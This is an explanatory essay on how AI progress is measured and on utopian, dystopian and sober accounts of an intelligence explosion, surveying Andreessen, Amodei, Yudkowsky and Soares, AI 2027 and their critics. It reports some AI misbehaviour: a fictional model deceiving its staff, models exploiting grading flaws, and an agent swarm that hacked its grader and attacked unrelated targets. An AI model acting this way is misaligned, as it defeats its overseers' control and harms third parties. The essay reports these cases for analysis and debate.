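# Utopian and dystopian accounts of AI progress, and the arguments against an intelligence explosion

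## Background: how AI progress is made, measured and argued over

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. Public accounts of where it leads tend to be either utopian, with AI removing great human limits such as scarcity and disease, or dystopian, with AI bringing ruin, subjugation or extinction. Both often rest on the claim that AI will soon do the work of improving AI, and that progress will then escape the control of the people who started it. This loop, in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more, is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). If the loop were strong enough, it would lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Judging whether that could happen requires knowing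 how laboratories improve AI now and how that improvement is measured.

### How a model gets better

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow in real text, measures the error (the "loss"), and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After trillions of these comparisons, the model predicts text well, and it has had to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning to do so.

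The second phase of training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make behavior that earned good grades more likely. This works best where a machine can do the grading, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this is why the method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, and why it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

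A finished model's capability depends on compute, data and method. Compute is the computing power used in training, and more of it allows a larger model, more text or more practice. Data matters because a model can generalise only from patterns in its examples. The quality of the method is called algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a new technique that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles algorithmic efficiency.

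Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. They add that a fuller accounting would also cover what models can do beyond predicting text, and whether a technique helps as much in a small training run as in a large one.

Efficiency and compute can substitute for each other. A laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its training methods can train roughly as if it had twice as many chips, without adding any. This makes self-improvement through software alone conceivable. New chips need factories and power stations, but an AI system that finds a better training method makes its successor more capable on existing hardware. The successor may then find further methods. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop, and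 most of the dispute over an intelligence explosion is about how strong it is.

Finding a better method takes experiments, which also use compute. A researcher who thinks a different way of filtering the data would help can test the idea with little compute by training two small models, one with the change and one without, and comparing them. Ideas that succeed in several such tests on increasingly large models may go into the final training run, the long and expensive run that produces the model a laboratory puts to use. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count training compute and experimental compute separately, and observe that laboratories often use a large part of their compute on experiments. They also separate out inference compute, which is used to run a finished model, whether for a customer or for AI research. The three uses compete for chips, so a laboratory that tests more ideas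 has less compute left for the final run.

The human work divides similarly. *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI development by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes engineering from research. Engineers write the code, build the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. An AI system could become very good at engineering and remain mediocre at research, and much depends on how far that has happened.

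### Two measures of progress

AI capability has no natural unit. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from zero to full marks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that a benchmark stays useful for one to three years. After that, the leading models all score near the top and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model therefore requires a measure that lasts longer than any single benchmark.

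Epoch's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one scale. The statistics come from school testing, where, as Epoch AI explains, examiners had to compare students who had sat different papers. The core of it is one formula:

expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch reports as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how steeply scores on it climb as models improve, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the bracket is zero and the expected score is one half. The calculation infers the difficulties from the many cases in which the same model has taken several tests, so nobody sets them by hand.

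In Epoch AI's data, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has an ECI of about 126. It scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ECI of 150. At its medium setting, it scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. GPT-4 is already close to the maximum score on GSM8K, and models of its class score about zero on FrontierMath, so neither test alone could measure the distance between the two models. The mock AIME links the two tests because its difficulty lies between theirs.

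Only differences between scores on Epoch AI's index are meaningful. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. There is no maximum score, and in principle a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. The index also shares the flaws of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to well-known benchmarks, and a specialised model may score low despite being excellent at its own subject.

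METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what models can do in terms of human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs for the task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) with a suite of 170 tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, which is a model that has tools and can take many steps, then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time grows. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

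For GPT-5 that point was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons are often misread. They measure tasks by how long people take to do them, not by how long an AI system works before it stops. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job, because METR's tasks are self-contained, can be checked by a computer, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are also for people new to a project, who are slower than colleagues with years of experience on it. Horizons can be very different in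 other fields. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

METR (2026) reports that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic puts the more recent pace at one doubling in roughly four months, which would multiply the horizon by eight in a year, compared with a little over three at the earlier pace. When the ECI appeared, Epoch AI found that a five-point gain in the index corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

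The measurements become less reliable at the top of the range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few very long tasks and many of the human times for those were guesses. Doublings of the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress, so a straight line on METR's chart can correspond to uneven gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

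### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest models now work as agents that write code, run it, read the result and carry on for hours. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. At Anthropic, its share of the code put into use had passed 80% by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In November METR added much longer tasks to its test suite and published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold a year. The models are weaker at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports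 that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, though METR does rate the newest models' performance on this work "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic improves its systems about twice as quickly as it did a year ago.

### The debate in dates

The argument about runaway self-improvement is much older than the systems that now make it urgent.

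- **1965:** The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote, in a line that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so set off an intelligence explosion.
- **1993:** Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and made "the singularity" the popular name for the break in history he expected to follow.
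- **2011 to 2021:** Sceptics replied in a run of essays, among them one by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen with Mark Greaves in 2011, one by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2017 and one by the writer Ted Chiang in 2021.
- **2025:** Two opposed visions appeared within weeks of each other, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads within a few years to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task), and *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to spread through society over decades.
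- **2026:** Self-improvement became an open aim of the laboratories, with Anthropic publishing an account of its own progress towards it and OpenAI pursuing a plan to build automated researchers.

AI researchers disagree about where AI progress will lead. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from the leading laboratories, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That count is a poor guide to opinion across the field, because the interviewers invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers on this subject. The interviews are more informative about where researchers disagree. Most interviewees expected AI to go from assisting programmers to developing AI on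 its own. Their predictions diverged only after that point, with the academics more doubtful of explosive growth than those at the laboratories.

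## What makes an account of AI utopian, dystopian or sober

Most public accounts of AI are about the stage on which Field and colleagues' interviewees disagreed, and they fall roughly into three kinds.

An account of AI is utopian when it is organised around the expectation that AI will remove humanity's great limits, including death, and dystopian when it is organised around the expectation of ruin. A passing hope or worry isn't enough. An account is sober when its author expects measurable limits and human institutions to determine AI's effects. "Sober" describes a position and isn't praise, since the sober accounts will prove badly wrong if AI progress does run away.

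The accounts also differ in who acts, how fast things change and whether anyone can alter the outcome. In utopian accounts the main actors are usually inventors and companies, change takes years rather than generations, and the good future arrives unless somebody blocks it. In dystopian accounts change is often just as fast, but the main actor is a machine or a few reckless firms, and disaster follows unless people stop in time. In sober accounts the main actors are the hospitals, employers and regulators that adopt a technology or refuse it, the process takes decades, and ordinary policy can shape the result. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay on AI's gradual spread, is the standard example of a sober account.

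### Framings, forecasts, risk arguments and hype

Framing a subject means choosing what to emphasise, which is different from making a prediction. A forecast names an event and a date, preferably with a probability, so that people can check it later. A risk argument gives reasons why a harm could happen, though the person making it may think the harm unlikely. A 5% chance of catastrophe would justify a lot of precaution, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

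Hype is a claim that goes beyond its evidence, and it can be pessimistic as well as optimistic. Some critics on the left dismiss alarm about superintelligence as "criti-hype", an exaggeration of AI's power that benefits the technology companies. Leigh Phillips discusses this charge in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), but thinks the dangers are real.

It is easy to slide from a risk argument to a forecast. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote a book that makes a conditional risk argument about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he also makes a forecast, putting the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. A reader could accept the argument and reject the forecast, perhaps because they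 think governments might halt the work or the technology might take another fifty years.

Scholars of technology also use the term "imaginary" for a vision of the future that states or companies back with money, laws and infrastructure. Richter (2026) explains in *Negotiating the future of AI* that frames and narratives, by contrast, are mainly matters of communication. Richter cites Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that the United States, China, France and Germany tell very similar stories about AI but have very different imaginaries of it.

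### Four hopes, each with its fear

Hopes and fears about intelligent machines are fairly similar across novels, films and policy papers. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works and sorted the hopes and fears in them into four pairs.

The hope of immortality is that AI will transform medicine and lengthen life, perhaps without limit. The matching fear is inhumanity, in which people seeking longer lives change themselves until they are more machine than human. Ease is freedom from drudgery, but it can lead to obsolescence once machines can do people's jobs as well as their chores. Gratification is the hope that AI will satisfy our desires, for instance as a friend who always listens, and the matching fear is alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to one another. Dominance is power over others, chiefly through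 smarter weapons, and it brings the fear of an uprising in which the AI turns against the people who built it.

Cave and Dihal see control as the link between each hope and its fear. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal said that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes are the same ones that would leave it free not to do so. This explains the fear of an uprising very well but the fear of inhumanity less well, since a person who gradually replaces a failing body with machinery isn't relying on a separate machine that could rebel.

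The pairs identify the subject of an account but not how extreme it is. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, turned them into eight statements for a British survey. Some described gradual change, such as AI making daily life easier. Others described crossing a threshold, such as AI letting us live forever or becoming the perfect friend, and the researchers considered those extreme. An account that expects AI to end death is therefore utopian, while one that only hopes for less housework is not. The categories also overlap. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's wording for obsolescence overlapped with alienation because it mentioned relationships as well as jobs.

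Only one of the eight, the uprising, requires a machine more powerful than people, and that machine need not have gained its power by improving itself.

### Strong and weak narratives

Another way to sort accounts of AI is by the kind of machine they describe. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, call a narrative strong if it gives AI humanlike or superhuman faculties, such as consciousness or general intelligence. A weak narrative describes systems that do particular jobs, such as translation, and the effects of using them. The terms come from an old distinction between strong and weak AI and don't refer to how important a narrative is. Bory and colleagues think weak narratives matter more to most users and want public debate to give these narratives more room.

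Whether a narrative about AI is weak or strong doesn't depend on whether it is fiction. Steven Soderbergh's film *Kimi* (2022) is a weak narrative because it is a thriller about a voice assistant and surveillance. That same year, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that a language model he was testing was sentient and wrote to his colleagues about it. The software was real, but his claim that it was sentient made his story a strong narrative.

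Part of this scheme is already out of date. Bory and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all existing AI was specific to one domain, so any account of general ability had to be about the future. By late 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, and a factual report of its past month's work would have sounded like a strong narrative two years earlier. It is still useful to ask whether the AI in an account exists.

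### Three utopian texts

Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is the most sweeping of the well-known utopian texts. He holds that more technology can solve any material problem. He wants energy use to rise a thousandfold and physical goods to become as cheap as pencils, and he thinks the human population could easily reach 50 billion. In his account, the main driver of progress is the "techno-capital machine", the philosopher Nick Land's term for markets and technology working together. He proposes to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He sees bad ideas as the obstacles and lists them as enemies, including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle. He calls it "a form of murder" if people die because the AI that would have saved them was slowed.

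Andreessen denies that he is a utopian, heading one passage "Not Utopia, But Close Enough" and saying that he takes people as they are. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. By the definition used here Meyer is right, because Andreessen promises an end to scarcity, even though he is modest about human nature. Andreessen also expects an "intelligence takeoff", though a looser one than I. J. Good's. He expects intelligence to rise both because AI improves and because more clever people join the economy and work with machines, and he never says that AI must redesign itself.

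In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He expects cures for most diseases, longer lives, better treatment of mental illness and faster growth in poor countries. The framing is utopian, but much of the reasoning is sober. Amodei rejects the idea that a superhuman AI would remake the world in days, because experiments take time, data is scarce, some problems are intrinsically hard, and laws and habits hold people back. He thinks these limits still leave room for a roughly tenfold speed-up. The 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists, so nobody can test the prediction yet.

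In January 2026 Amodei published a long warning as a sequel to his hopeful essay about AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he fears governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong, but he remains optimistic that people will manage if they are candid about the threats. Both essays describe the same machine, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Since one author can write both a hopeful and a frightening account of the same technology, it is safer to apply labels such as utopian and dystopian to texts than to people.

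Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes rapid AI progress in a calm tone in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025. He opens by saying that "the takeoff has started" and that digital superintelligence is close, then immediately adds that life still looks ordinary, with no robots in the streets and people still dying of disease. Later he describes the help that AI already gives AI researchers as a larval form of self-improvement.

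Altman's post says the takeoff has already started, which leaves no decision about whether to start it, only about how to live with it. Fortune (2025) treated the post's opening as a forecast and wrote that new research suggested Altman might be right. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the post's reassurance in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, arguing that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it won't be.

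### Two warnings

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its thesis. Engineers train a modern AI until it scores well rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot then inspect it to find out what aims it has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would almost certainly end up with aims that leave no room for people, and that people would lose a conflict with it because it would be so much more capable. In their account, AI companies control the outcome until a superintelligence exists, so an international ban could prevent the disaster entirely. Once the machine exists, it controls the outcome and people can no longer prevent the disaster. Critics often call people with this view fatalists, but the label fits poorly because the book argues for a policy.

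The weakest part of the case is its certainty. It is widely accepted that nobody can verify a system's aims, but it is harder to show that nearly all unverified aims are lethal and that no smaller accident would first teach people how to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from weaker systems may fail on the first system strong enough to defeat humanity, and that people would not get a second attempt. Their argument covers any route to superintelligence by today's methods, so it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, though Yudkowsky has long expected a fast route.

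Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a shorter and more guarded warning in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. This warning is easier to investigate than most because researchers can already look for that behaviour. Its accuracy as a forecast will be harder to judge, because "high" isn't a number and Christiano could have been right about the risk even if there is no takeover by the end of 2029.

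Christiano warns of a dystopian outcome, since a takeover would mean subjugation or worse. But seeing a high risk of takeover is weaker than expecting one, and his remarks are closer to an argument about the risk by a certain date than to the story Yudkowsky and Soares tell.

### Hope and fear don't settle the question of an explosion

Thelot's (2026) essay for the Social Science Research Council, *The AI Apocalypse*, describes AI optimists and doomers as two groups awaiting the same singularity, one expecting abundance and the other harm. Many people fit that description, though how much the two groups share is a separate dispute. Others are hopeful or fearful about AI without expecting an intelligence explosion.

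Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, is one of them. He is a committed techno-optimist who has also published a small calculation to show why an AI that designs its own successors need not set off an intelligence explosion. Stephen Messer, co-founder of Collective[i], is more exuberant. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, promises "the most magical stretch of history" and dismisses superintelligence as a story told by people with something to sell. Part of his evidence is that American unemployment has stayed between 4.3% and 4.5%. That is a fair reply to anyone who said AI would already have eliminated most office jobs, but it has no bearing on whether machines will one day outthink people.

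Dystopian accounts can also do without an intelligence explosion. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) describes AI's problems as widespread and multiplying, but none of them involves a machine that kills everyone. Branko Marcetic goes further in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He retells a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot made up a claim that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off before officials looked into the report and called off the operation.

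Marcetic's article is hard to classify. Its framing is dystopian, since he writes of profound danger to the human race and points out that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear. But he attributes the danger to institutions trusting error-prone software too readily, which is the kind of cause a sober account would give. He also doesn't speak for Jacobin as a whole. Phillips defended the warnings about superintelligence there a week earlier, and the magazine's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), by Garrison Lovely, discusses a book that offers an alternative to the usual choice between "utopianism and apocalypse".

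*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a different sort of hard case because it has two endings. A fictional American company automates its own research, progress accelerates, and the staff find evidence that their newest model is deceiving them. Both endings include an intelligence explosion, but they diverge because of a single decision by a few people. In one, the company continues because it fears losing its lead over China, and within a few years AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, it slows down, makes the model's reasoning readable again and builds a superintelligence that obeys. Prosperity follows, though a small committee holds most of the power.

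| | Expects an explosion, or something close to it | Doubts an explosion, or doesn't rely on one |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly hopeful** | Altman; Andreessen, loosely; *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Naam; Messer |
| **Mainly fearful** | Yudkowsky and Soares; *AI 2027*, race ending | Grossman; Marcetic in Jacobin |

Much of the industry's own writing belongs in the upper left of the table, but the lower left also includes accounts from people inside the industry. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", in a post that *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces. Amodei's hopeful essay falls between the columns because it describes a very capable machine and a world that slows it down. Evidence against an explosion would weaken the accounts on the left and barely affect those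 on the right.

### One autumn of mathematics, told three ways

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved open mathematics problems faster than ever before. A writer could tell the story of those few months as one of triumph or of damage, or could carefully count the results.

Recent results in AI mathematics are easy to present as a triumph in which one barrier falls after another. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, and QbitAI (September 2026) reported the news under the headline *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In October, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November after more than 160 years of human attempts. The "wall" in QbitAI's headline, however, was a set of test problems whose answers people already knew, not problems that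 nobody had solved.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had meanwhile described the companies' campaign as harmful. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues (September 2026) accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, when a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. They dispute the value of the solutions rather than their correctness, so solving more problems would not answer their objection.

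OpenAI's October release held 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore made headway on roughly 9% of them, and the share it solved outright must be lower, since the 9% includes partial progress. That rate is less modest than it sounds, because these were open problems and most of them got only one prompt. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), which leaves around 400 for human readers to check.

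## Whether utopians and dystopians share the same assumptions and interests

Some critics refuse to choose between the hopeful and the fearful accounts of AI because they regard them as one account. Calcalist's *Artificial intelligence discourse dominated by utopian and dystopian prophecies* made this case in April 2023, soon after thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to AI development. According to the article, the fascinated and the frightened belong to the same camp. The charge combines five claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others. They are that utopians and dystopians alike

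- treat AI as an agent separate from the people and institutions that make it,
- treat its arrival as near or inevitable,
- overstate what it can do,
- draw attention away from the harm it already does, and
- serve the companies that build it.

### An agent apart from its makers

On this view, both camps blame AI for dangers that come from the organisations behind it. Calcalist quotes a statement by DAIR, computer scientist Timnit Gebru's research institute: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." *AI as Normal Technology* similarly objects to treating AI as a "separate species". In a talk covered in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, described superintelligence as a collective system that has existed for thousands of years, and warned that separating AI from people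 makes it dangerous and unproductive.

DAIR is right about accountability, but an AI system can still do things its makers never asked for. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Whoever runs such agents is answerable for what they do, even if nobody ordered it, but an account that mentions only the people responsible leaves out the agents' own behavior.

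Most of the prominent warnings do mention AI's owners. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the way companies train their models, and Coxon's resignation post accused two companies by name. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", in a passage that Axios quotes. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" and says that the danger depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. The criticism fits Andreessen better, since people in his "techno-capital machine" are mostly beneficiaries of progress or obstacles to it.

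### Near, inevitable, or both

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, gives the fullest version of the charge that AI progress is presented as inevitable. He argues that when executives say nobody can stop progress, they mean nobody can stop them. He also observes that forecasts have long placed human-level AI between five and twenty years ahead, which is close enough to justify investing at once but far enough away to postpone any reckoning.

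Someone can believe powerful AI is near without believing it is inevitable, just as a person can expect a new airport to open in 2030 and still campaign against it. The signatories of the 2023 letter thought powerful AI might be close, and they asked for a halt because they thought people could still stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares propose their ban for the same reason.

The accusation is fairer when made against the heads of the companies. Altman has written that the takeoff is already under way. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", although he thinks the belief that doom is inevitable is false and self-fulfilling. In November he still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. O'Sullivan objects that every company can use this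 reasoning, since each can point to a less careful rival.

Whether a pause is infeasible depends largely on whether the United States and China could agree on one. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks they should try. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and resuming slowly only if negotiations fail. Two people who both worry about superintelligence therefore disagree about whether a pause is feasible, although critics say everyone in their camp assumes it is not.

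Many utopians and dystopians do believe that powerful AI is near, a prediction with a poor record. In one of Calcalist's examples, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who died in 2016, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "in our lifetime". Past failures are a reason to demand good evidence for current forecasts, but they can't show that those forecasts are wrong.

### A shared ancestry

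Some scholars trace the common ground to older beliefs and anxieties. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci popularised the phrase "apocalyptic AI" in a 2010 book of that name. He argued that popular works by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and the saved receive new bodies. Thelot reads the recent warnings similarly and concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

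That conclusion doesn't follow, because a danger can resemble a religious story and still be real. Floods appear throughout scripture, for example, and cities still need flood defences. The resemblance is a good reason to check whether a writer has replaced evidence with a familiar plot, but it isn't evidence of how fast AI will improve. Amodei himself complains that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 wrote about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way.

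Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the origins in more recent movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to enhance human bodies and minds), extropianism and cosmism (settling space and becoming new kinds of beings), singularitarianism (expecting a superhuman intelligence fairly soon), rationalism (Yudkowsky's community for better reasoning), effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good) and longtermism (giving great weight to the far future). DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their paper on the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The paper traces the values behind that pursuit to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

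In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises that would surprise most people, including that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about almost everything except elections, free speech and equality before the law. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman.

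Brennan's argument is the stronger one. Utopians and dystopians do share premises, but this matters little when Yudkowsky would ban AI development and Andreessen calls delaying it murder. The eugenic ancestry of their ideas matters even less, since eugenicists also founded much of modern statistics, and their statistical methods still work.

### Whether both camps overstate what AI can do

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science and technology studies, coined "criti-hype" in 2021. Horning explains in *The postman always rings twice* that the word describes critics who take the extravagant claims of developers and executives at face value. Such critics end up advertising the product they attack, because when they warn that a program will soon control everyone, they also tell investors that it works. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, extended the criticism to both AI boosters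 and doomers in their 2025 book *The AI Con*.

Vinsel identified a real habit. Calcalist recalls IBM's Watson as a machine that was going to cure cancer, and someone who had repeated IBM's promises about it and then worried about the future of doctors would have been engaging in criti-hype. But the word is useful only after somebody has checked the underlying claim. Calcalist's article shows the danger of skipping that step. In 2023 it repeated a verdict from the 1980s that programs lack the common sense of a four-year-old, and added that this "remains true even today". Over the next three years, AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

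The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a current version of the claim in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a response to several Anthropic employees' warnings that the AI they were building could kill billions of people. He states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. This is at least the right kind of objection, because it concerns the technology rather than the people who talk about it.

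In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three predictions: within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, this will soon produce AI far more capable than any human, and the world will change radically shortly afterwards. He is sceptical of all three, but he thinks responsible sceptics must give up several popular arguments. They can no longer reasonably dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities these systems plainly have, predict confidently that progress is about to hit a wall, or assume that human thought depends on something no machine could reproduce.

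Williams also points to the sceptics' own forecasting errors. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

A responsible sceptic can still doubt the predicted speed and scale of change, because predicting a transformation larger and faster than any in history requires extraordinary evidence. Williams adds that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive, so sceptics must accept that they could be wrong, and governments should take that possibility seriously.

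However, his title is more generous than his argument. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years and someone who expects it in sixty agree on the direction, but almost every practical decision depends on which of them is right. The claim of overstatement therefore applies only to pace and size, and doesn't refute anyone who merely says that AI is already very capable and improving quickly.

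### Attention and present harms

O'Sullivan's other main complaint is about what he calls "the abandoned present". Officials discuss hypothetical machines while software sets the pace for Amazon's warehouse workers, and moderators in poor countries look at images of abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter them. He argues that political attention has gone elsewhere, citing the American executive order on AI, which placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, and Britain's taskforce on extreme risks.

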